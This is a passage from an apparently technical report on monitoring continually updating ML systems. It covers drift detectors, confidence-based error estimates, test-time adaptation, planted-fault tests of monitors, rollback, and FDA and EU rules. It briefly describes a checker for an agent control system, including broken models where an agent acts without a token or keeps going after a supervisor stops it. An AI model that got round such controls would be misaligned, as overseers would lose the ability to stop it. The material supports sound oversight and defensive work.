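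In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried many such tests on images, at a time when few machine learning systems checked their incoming data. The best test overall compared the probabilities a trained classifier gave each label, rather than the images themselves. It detected 47% of the simulated changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. Faint noise was much harder to detect, at 10% even with 10,000 images.

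Some detected changes did no harm. When the old pictures showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other, the test raised an alarm, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently.

A test on inputs can detect a decline in performance only when the inputs change. The bad update that lowers the support system to 85% changes the model but not the customers' questions, so an input test would miss it. It would also miss a change in the correct answers, for example if a manufacturer shortened its warranty and customers kept asking the same questions.

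Monitoring outputs can detect some bad updates. If the system normally approves 30% of refund requests and approves 45% after an update, somebody should investigate. But if the update wrongly approves 5% of requests and wrongly refuses another 5%, the approval rate stays at 30% and the test misses the errors. A change in outputs can also come from the updated model, different requests, or both. The company can separate these causes by running the previous version on today's requests. If that version also approves 45%, the requests have changed.

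### The arithmetic of harmless change

A system that updates every night changes all the time, and most of the changes do no harm. Suppose 20 noticeable changes occur in a year and 4 of them cause a failure. A detector catches 95% of the failures but also raises an alarm for 60% of the harmless changes. The company can expect

4 × 0.95 = 3.8 useful alarms and 16 × 0.60 = 9.6 needless ones.

Only 28% of the alarms are useful. If just one of the 20 changes caused a failure, the share would fall to 8%, although the detector would be no worse. In general, if a share π of changes cause failures, and the detector raises an alarm for a share d of these and a share f of the harmless ones, the useful share of alarms is

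πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

These rates are realistic. Cao and colleagues compared several detectors on programs that agents had written, including their general monitor, which learns the usual ranges of many statistics from normal runs. With the rates they measured in the game Seaquest, the same 20 changes would produce these results:

| Detector | Useful alarms | Needless alarms | Failures missed | Useful share of alarms |
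|---|---|---|---|---|
| General monitor | 3.8 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 26% |
| The program's own checks | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Rule based on the number of rescues | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 68% |
| Monitor that the agent wrote on request | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 70% |

The last row comes from a larger set of programs than the others, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. The Seaquest records also show how many divers the program rescued, which gave all of these detectors an advantage that the support company lacks. In AppWorld, where a program cannot see whether its report is correct, the general monitor's rates would give 1.6 useful alarms, 6.4 needless ones and 2.4 missed failures.

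A language model may be better at telling failures from harmless changes. When Cao and colleagues gave Codex the Seaquest records afterwards, it classified the program as failing in 94% of the failing episodes and in 9% of those with a harmless change, but those records also included the rescues.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer, and a drop in these probabilities may indicate more mistakes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn this into an estimate of accuracy for a model that does not change. They use graded examples to choose a threshold t such that

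share of answers with confidence below t = share of answers that are wrong.

The estimated error rate on new, ungraded answers is then the share with confidence below t.

Suppose ten graded answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.51, and two are wrong. A threshold of 0.70 leaves two answers below it. These need not be the two wrong ones, because the method matches only the totals. If three of the next ten answers fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 30%.

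On new photographs of the kinds of object the model had learned, the best version of this method was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for an estimate based on average confidence. When familiar categories contained unfamiliar members, such as new kinds of animal, its average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points. The launch of a new product would be a similar change for the support company, and that is when it most needs a reliable estimate.

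Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Suppose a simple program sorts complaints into lost and late parcels by labelling every angry message "lost" and every calm one "late". In a graded sample, half the parcels are lost. Customers are angry about 90% of the lost parcels and 30% of the late ones, so 60% of messages are angry and the program is wrong 20% of the time. Later, the share of angry messages rises to 78%. This could have happened in two ways:

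- More parcels go missing, and customers react to lost and late parcels as they did before. In that case 80% of the parcels are lost, and the error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.
- The mix of messages changes, but an angry message is as likely as before to be about a late parcel. The program is wrong about 25% of angry messages and 12.5% of calm ones, so the error rate is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 22%.

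The program receives the same messages and gives the same answers in both cases, so the company cannot calculate from the messages and answers whether the program has improved or got worse.

### Updates that raise confidence

An update can break the threshold method even if the requests stay the same. Suppose the support system gets 8% of answers wrong and 8% of its answers have a confidence below 0.70. The bad update raises the error rate to 15% but also makes the model more confident, so only 5% of answers fall below 0.70. The estimated error rate therefore falls to 5%, even though the true rate has nearly doubled.

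After each update, the company can set a new threshold by running the new version on the graded requests and checking its answers. If 15% of the answers are wrong, the company sets the threshold so that 15% of all the answers have confidence below it. This works only if the update affects confidence in much the same way on the graded requests as on live ones.

Some systems make themselves more confident by design. Test-time adaptation changes a model's weights while it is in use, without correct answers to learn from. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a common approach that minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, or

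H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible labels. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. Each adjustment therefore pushes the model towards more confident predictions.

*WISE-ATTA* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that many changes lower a model's confidence without changing the label it predicts. If fog reduces the model's confidence in "cat" from 95% to 60%, restoring that confidence is harmless when the picture shows a cat but reinforces a mistake when it shows a dog.

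After such an adjustment, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports results from adapting a model to blurred images with different random seeds. Two runs ended with almost the same entropy (0.247 and 0.241, where lower means more confident), but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, tripled as a model adapted to noisy images, even though the type of noise stayed the same.

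### A lower limit on the error rate

Schirmer and colleagues designed a monitor for models that adapt in this way. It flags an answer when the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest probability, exceeds a threshold. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is always true that

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged.

Without outcomes, the company knows only the share flagged. The monitor therefore borrows a figure from the original graded examples and uses the lower limit

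error rate ≥ live share flagged − original share flagged but correct.

This limit assumes that, averaged over the time since monitoring began, the live share flagged but correct is no larger than the original share flagged but correct plus the live share wrong but not flagged.

Suppose the original share flagged but correct was 4%. Three situations show how the limit behaves:

| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but correct | Wrong but not flagged | True error rate | Lower limit |
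|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decline | 19% | 6% | 3% | 16% | 15% |
| Harmless change that makes the model unsure | 19% | 12% | 1% | 8% | 15% |
| Update that makes the model overconfident | 5% | 1% | 11% | 15% | 1% |

The assumption protects the company from false alarms but not from misses. In the ordinary decline, it holds because 6% is less than 4% + 3%, and the limit is close to the true value. The harmless change breaks it, because 12% is more than 4% + 1%, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. The overconfident update satisfies it, but the limit is so low that the monitor raises no alarm.

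To reduce such misses, Schirmer and colleagues adjust the threshold as the model adapts. They run each new version on the same 1,000 graded examples and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the new version is overconfident on these examples too, a stricter threshold can make up for it. They use the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor and, in most tests, tolerate an increase of five points.

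In these tests, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary photographs. When the researchers added heavy noise, it raised one within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. They also made one model adapt so fast that it soon gave every picture the same label, and the monitor detected this shortly afterwards. The monitor failed under severe changes with methods that adapt only a model's last layer, because the model's uncertainty then varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A measure based on how far an image lies from the typical example of its predicted class worked better in those cases.

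The researchers used the correct labels to confirm that their assumption held in nearly all the tests, but a company without labels cannot make this check.

A frozen copy of the original model can provide a second signal. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting systems that learn the true values later and use them to correct a frozen model's forecasts. After a lasting change in the data, a monitor of the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same monitor raised no alarms when it used the adapted system's errors. The lack of alarms is appropriate if the adaptation has dealt with the change, and on four of the five datasets the adapted system made smaller errors than the frozen model after a change. On the fifth, weather data, its errors were between 2 and 323 times as large as the frozen model's.

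Han and colleagues also found that overlap between forecasts can cause false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values, but the guarantee behind the monitor does not allow for such overlap. In a simulation where nothing changed, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the values were separate and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. A company that applies such a test every morning to a seven-day average makes the same mistake, because consecutive averages share six of their seven days.

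### Agreement and relations between answers

If a question has one correct answer, two models that disagree cannot both be right. One method that Garg and colleagues tested trains two models on the same data with different random choices, and takes their rate of disagreement as the error rate. It misses any mistake that the models share. Suppose each model is wrong on 15% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12%. If each is wrong alone on another 3%, they disagree on 6%, so the method estimates an error rate of 6% instead of 15%. On a set of Amazon reviews, this method was off by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the best threshold method. Successive versions of the support system are especially likely to share mistakes, because each learns partly from earlier versions' answers.

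Disagreement is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much an update could have changed accuracy. If tonight's version and last night's disagree on 3% of today's requests, their accuracies on the full set can differ by at most three percentage points, because any answer they share is right or wrong for both. The company can calculate this limit for all 10,000 requests without knowing any outcomes. But the limit does not show which version is better, and a loss of 0.2 points a night would fall well within it. The company would also need a reliable way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

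Relation checks compare a system's answers to different requests. If the support system refuses a refund after 40 days, it should also refuse one after 50, and rewording the question should not change the answer. Nam and colleagues apply a similar check to images. They alter a picture's style inside the model while trying to preserve its content, and count how often the label stays the same. If it stays the same for 17 of 20 alterations, the method initially estimates an 85% chance that the label is correct. This method reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional ones.

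A model that gives every picture the same label would always pass this check, so Nam and colleagues lower the estimate when a model shows signs of this collapse. The refund checks have a similar weakness. If the system wrongly applies a 60-day refund period, it will approve refunds after 40 and 50 days however the customer words the question, and so satisfy both relations. Checking the answers against the company's records would still expose the mistake.

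### Adding a small graded sample

When the requests and answers fit several error rates equally well, collecting more of them won't show which rate is right, so the company needs other evidence. In the parcel example, staff could spend a few hours tracing 100 of the angry customers' parcels. If more parcels are going missing, about 8 of the 100 will turn out to be late. If the mix of messages has changed instead, about 25 will.

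Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed for graded answers by adding ungraded ones. Another model judges the ungraded answers, and the graded ones correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's error rate on ungraded answers + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on graded answers.

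Suppose the judge marks 11% of the support system's ungraded answers as wrong. Among 100 answers that staff have graded, it catches 10 of the 15 mistakes and marks no correct answer as wrong. It therefore underestimates the error rate on the graded answers by 5 points, and adding those to the 11% gives an estimated error rate of 16%. The standard error is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the 100 grades alone, so using the judge helps about as much as grading 160 more answers. A judge that often disagreed with staff would help much less, but the estimate would still be right on average as long as staff chose the 100 answers at random.

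In one of their tests, noise gradually made an image classifier worse, and its error rate passed the limit at step 600. At each step the monitor received one graded image and 15 ungraded ones. It raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the graded images. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the classifier stayed fixed and their method of adjusting the threshold is meant for models that adapt. In a test with a question-answering language model, errors passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and step 530 without it. In both tests, detection depended mostly on the graded examples.

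Staff can also choose which cases to grade. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked the original model's answers on the images that looked most clearly new. They could tell whether a change was harmful by labeling between one in a hundred and one in a thousand of the images. Because the method selects unusual inputs, it would not help with the bad update, which gives wrong answers to ordinary questions.

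For a robot, the new evidence can come from trial runs in the place where it will work. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test for choosing among K settings of a robot that adapts in use. To keep the total risk of approving a bad setting below δ, the test allows each setting a risk of δ/K. With ten settings, a total risk of 5% and a maximum acceptable failure rate of 10%, a setting with no failures needs 51 trial runs to be approved, because 0.9⁵¹ is just under 0.005. The proof assumes that the robot's store of examples stays fixed, so the guarantee from those runs no longer holds once an update changes the store.

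## Testing the monitor and acting on an alarm

A monitor can also fail silently. If the support company's monitor raises no alarm for months, the answers may be good, or somebody may have renamed a column in the log so that the monitor reads only blank entries. The company can test the monitor by planting a fault and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### Checks that could not fail

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a detector of faked medical images, such as a brain scan with an added tumour. Its weights stay fixed, but over 20 rounds it writes notes about its mistakes and builds its own image-analysis tools. In each round it classifies 40 labelled images, studies its errors and proposes changes. A gate runs the detector with and without each change, and rejects the change if it makes the detector get fewer of the 40 images right or lose more than one correct answer on 100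 other images.

For about a day, the gate accepted every proposal. Its scoring code was meant to compare the correct label, stored in each image record, with the detector's verdict, stored in a separate output. A five-character bug swapped the two, so the code looked for the label in the output and the verdict in the image record. It found neither, treated the two missing values as equal and marked every answer as correct. Both versions scored 100% in every comparison. The main results stayed accurate because separate code produced them. Chen and Feng noticed the bug when a log showed a score of 100% but also showed that the detector had recognised no real images and no fakes.

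With the broken gate, the detector finished at 69.5% accuracy, and the same configuration later reached 87.0% with a working gate. Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the gate, which probably overstates its effect. When they repeated the working configuration with different learning images, it scored only 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs average 79.3%, about 10 points above the result with the broken gate. The original detector scored 79.5%, so the unchecked changes did make it worse.

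The 67 empty checks in Wu's personal assistant had a similar cause. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a file, but these checks had it in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty string, got no error and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this when a newly added check still passed after Wu deliberately broke the rule it was meant to enforce. Elsewhere in the assistant, a summary counted results marked "fail" but ignored those marked "error", so it reported that every rule held even though some checks had crashed.

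### Planting faults

Wu now tests every new check by breaking the system on purpose, confirming that the check detects the fault, and then undoing the damage. Software engineers use a similar method, mutation testing, to find gaps in their tests. A program makes one small change to the code at a time and runs the tests on each altered copy. For example, it might change a refund limit from 30 days to 31. If every test still passes, the tests don't check that limit exactly. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them and an engineer has to set them aside.

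*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies the idea to formal checkers. In Soni's software for running AI agents, an agent can act only with a single-use token that a control program has issued for that action. A checker examines all 291 states that a small model of this software can reach and confirms that none breaks the rule. It must also reject deliberately broken models. One allows an action without a token, another lets an agent reuse a token, and a third lets an agent continue after a supervisor has stopped it. The checker finds the shortest routes to these violations, which take 4, 5 and 8 steps respectively. The ordinary test suite includes the broken models, so a change that stopped the checker from finding faults would fail a test.

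Soni's checkers reject all 40 broken models written to test them. This shows that the checkers can detect faults, but it is weak evidence of how many unforeseen faults they would catch, because Soni wrote the software, the checkers and the faults. Coverage is also uneven, with only three broken models for the first six rules. Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded, and that the models are small and leave out the learned parts of the system.

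Chen and Feng added a health check to their gate. Without the proposed change, the detector must reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct in that round. If it doesn't, the system ignores the gate's decision and accepts any change that runs safely, although it may later remove a change that performs badly. A company would do better to stop updating until someone repairs the gate.

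The health check also applies to another failure that Chen and Feng describe. In round 10 of one run, the gate accepted seven changes that had each passed on their own but together made the detector much more likely to label an image real. It finished the run recognising 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, compared with 60% and 99% for the original detector. Overall accuracy was 83.0%, which looked acceptable. But in the gate's later comparisons, the current and proposed versions both scored near zero, so no proposal could make the score noticeably worse. Requiring a minimum score of 70% would have exposed this. Chen and Feng don't explain why the scores were near zero when the detector still got most of the main test images right, so the gate may have had another fault.

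The same minimum might not have exposed the five-character bug, which made scores too high. If the faulty code had also calculated the 70%, it would have reported 100%. The researchers could test the gate better by planting a fault, such as a set of answers that label every image fake. About half the images are real, so these answers should score about 50%, well below the current detector. If the gate accepted them, it would be broken.

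### How much a planted-fault test proves

Suppose the support company plants 20 faults and its monitor catches them all. If the monitor's true detection rate is p, the chance of catching all 20 is p²⁰. The 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 86% of such faults. If the monitor had missed one of the 20, that figure would be 78%. The monitor would have to catch all 59 of 59 test faults to show, with the same confidence, a detection rate of at least 95%.

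This calculation applies only to the kind of fault the company planted, and it assumes the company chose faults of that kind at random. If all 20 faults raised the error rate to 20%, the result would not show whether the monitor can catch a rise to 12%, which a bet tuned to 20% usually misses. The company also needs to run the monitor on normal records, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would catch every planted fault. If the monitor raises no alarm in 20 normal periods, its false-alarm rate per period could still be as high as 14%.

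The easiest test is to add errors to a copy of the graded records, but this checks only the monitor's arithmetic. To also test the earlier steps, the company could mix known wrong answers into the 100 that staff grade each day. It would have to list these answers separately, remove them before calculating the real error rate, and keep them away from customers and out of the training data.

The test should continue until the alarm reaches a person. Despite having three independent alarms, Wu's assistant once lost its gateway, the program that passes on messages, for nine hours. A filter for quiet hours blocked both notification channels, including the emergency one. Another program recorded a warning but didn't send it to anyone. A third restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that it worked. Wu now requires such alarms to travel by a route that doesn't depend on the failing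 service.

Wu also ran a test with 16 planted failures, ten of them based on known incidents. The first run missed some of the 16, and the checks caught them all only after Wu added new checks for the missed failures. The final score shows that the added checks worked on those cases, but it can't be used in the formula above because Wu had adjusted the checks to fit the failures.

### Stopping updates and restoring a saved version

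When the monitor raises an alarm, the support company can respond in this order:

1. Stop further updates.
2. Restore a saved version.
3. Find out whether the update or the world caused the problem.
4. Repair the cause.
5. Test the repaired system and the monitor before allowing updates again.

Stopping updates comes first because the next one may learn from the bad version's answers, but the company still needs a way to release repairs. In one of Chen and Feng's runs, the detector accepted a harmful note in the first round, and a limit on further changes then held back the corrections. The run finished at 63.0%.

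Restoring a saved version quickly limits the damage, but the model's weights may be only part of what changed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, write the state of such a system after k rounds as

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ).

Here Θ stands for the weights, and H for the instructions, memory, tools and other code that the system uses in its work. Φ is the procedure that updates the system, including the tests that decide which changes to keep, and D is the collected experience. Each round starts from all four, so a fault in any of them can survive a restoration of the weights:

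| Part that remains faulty | Example in the support system | Result after restoring only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, memory or code (H) | A stored note gives the wrong refund period | The old model reads the note and repeats the mistake |
| Update procedure or tests (Φ) | The gate accepts every candidate | The next bad update also passes |
| Collected experience (D) | The records list wrong answers as solved | The next training run teaches the same mistakes |

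The company should therefore save matching copies of all four parts under one version number. It may not want to restore all the old data, because the newer records could include correct answers about a new product. If each record names the version that gave the answer, staff can remove only the bad version's answers. If the tests have changed too, an evaluator outside the system must judge them, under Zhou and colleagues' rule.

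A faulty component can also affect other components that learned from it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict the results of a robot's actions. A robot that learns by practising inside such a model may keep the model's biases after it stops using the model, in which case replacing the faulty model would not correct the robot's behaviour.

Restoring an old version can also discard useful changes. Chen and Feng tested a rule that automatically restored the best saved version whenever accuracy fell by more than three points. Final accuracy was 82.5% with the rule and 87.0% without it. They attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of later improvements, but results varied between repeated runs by much more than 4.5 points, so chance could explain the difference.

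Operators also need to practise restoring a system before an emergency. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. Soni requires every accepted change to be reversible in one step, and a checker confirms this for all 72 possible inputs to a small model of the gate. This is a useful design rule, but it doesn't show that a real server will load the old files and work with the current database. The support company could test that by regularly restoring a full copy of the system on a test server and timing it.

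Restoring an earlier version doesn't undo what the system has already done. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failed trial with a physical robot can't simply be rolled back. Neither can a refund already paid or wrong advice that a customer has followed. Suppose the bad update ran for two and a half days, introducing mistakes in 9% of answers and correcting mistakes in 2%. The company can run the restored version on the 25,000 requests from that period and look for answers that conflict with the ones customers received. Staff would have about 2,750 conversations to review, including nearly all of the 2,250 in which the update had introduced a mistake.

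### Whether the update or the world changed

To find the cause, the company can run the old and new versions on requests from last month and from today. It should grade each answer by the rules that applied on the day of the request. The results might look like this:

| Cause | Old version, last month's requests | New version, last month's requests | Old version, today's requests | New version, today's requests |
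|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update | 92% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| The world | 92% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| Both | 92% | 85% | 86% | 80% |

Staff can quickly check whether the update is to blame. If it broke 9% of answers and fixed 2%, the formula for comparing two versions gives a sample of about 140 requests, each run through both versions. The two answers would differ on about 15 of these. At two minutes an answer, staff could grade both answers to all 15 in an hour. To find out whether the world has changed, they also have to grade the answers that are the same in both versions.

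Restoring the old version won't help if the errors come only from a change in the world. In the table, both versions get only 86% of today's requests right, as might happen after a new product launches. Restoring an old version can also make things worse. Suppose the company has shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30, and the latest version has begun to learn the new rule. The old version would again tell customers they have 60 days. The company could add the new rule to the system's instructions or pass refund questions to staff until it has trained a version on correct answers.

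If both versions still answer about 92% of today's requests correctly, the alarm may have been false, or the monitor may have broken. The company should then repeat the tests with planted faults and normal records.

### Repairing the cause and testing again

Fixing one instance of a mistake may not stop it from recurring. Wu corrected a program that used a software component without loading it, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other programs. Wu now turns many such lessons into automatic searches of the whole system, and reports that no mistake covered by a search has returned. The study lasted only about eight weeks, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The support company could do the equivalent by adding the failed requests to the protected cases that every candidate must pass.

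The retest should use the same conditions as the live system. One of Wu's fixes worked on the development machine but failed twice in a day on the machine that ran the assistant. Staff also need to test all the changes together. In Chen and Feng's run with seven harmless-looking changes, finding the harmful combination could have required testing up to 128 versions. They later added a check that rejects the whole batch if the share of real or fake images recognised changes markedly. It made no false rejections in 40 rounds, although the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 7%.

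A monitor that also makes repairs can cause new failures. Wu's program compared the planned job schedule with the actual one and corrected any differences. A bug made it add duplicate entries three times, so Wu restricted it to reporting differences. Automatically restoring a saved version is safer than inventing a repair, but the company should still test the restoration program separately from the monitor.

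### What the rules leave to the developer

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules based mainly on testing before release become less effective if a model continues to learn. A model that was safe when tested could lose its safety training or learn from manipulated data. They suggest monitoring after release as a possible answer, but say that much depends on how the learning works in practice.

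US rules for medical devices allow the regulator to review future updates in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), this can cover updates that software makes automatically as well as those made by people. The plan should contain:

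- a description of the planned changes and the performance they should achieve
- a protocol for managing data, retraining, evaluating and releasing updates, with pass criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

In the 2025 edition of its guidance, which the National Law Review dates to 18 August, the FDA asks for the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and a manufacturer that releases a significant change outside the plan, or doesn't follow the protocol, will probably need a new authorisation. The FDA can also seize the device or seek a court order.

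The law also limits the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues studied. Manufacturers often get a device authorised by comparing it with an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The manufacturer decides which changes to propose, what data to test them on and what counts as a pass, although the FDA reviews these choices. The law allows the FDA to require a notification when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. But a manufacturer can report only the failures it knows about, so the value of this requirement depends on how well it monitors the device.

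The EU AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. A shop's support system would not normally be one of them. Before release, the provider must check the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count.

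Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a monitoring plan that suits the risks. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

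For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they have more freedom than a manufacturer whose plan the FDA reviews. They choose which future changes to include and how to measure performance. The Act sets no minimum detection rate for a monitor, so the provider must also decide how large a failure its monitor needs to catch and how to test that it does.
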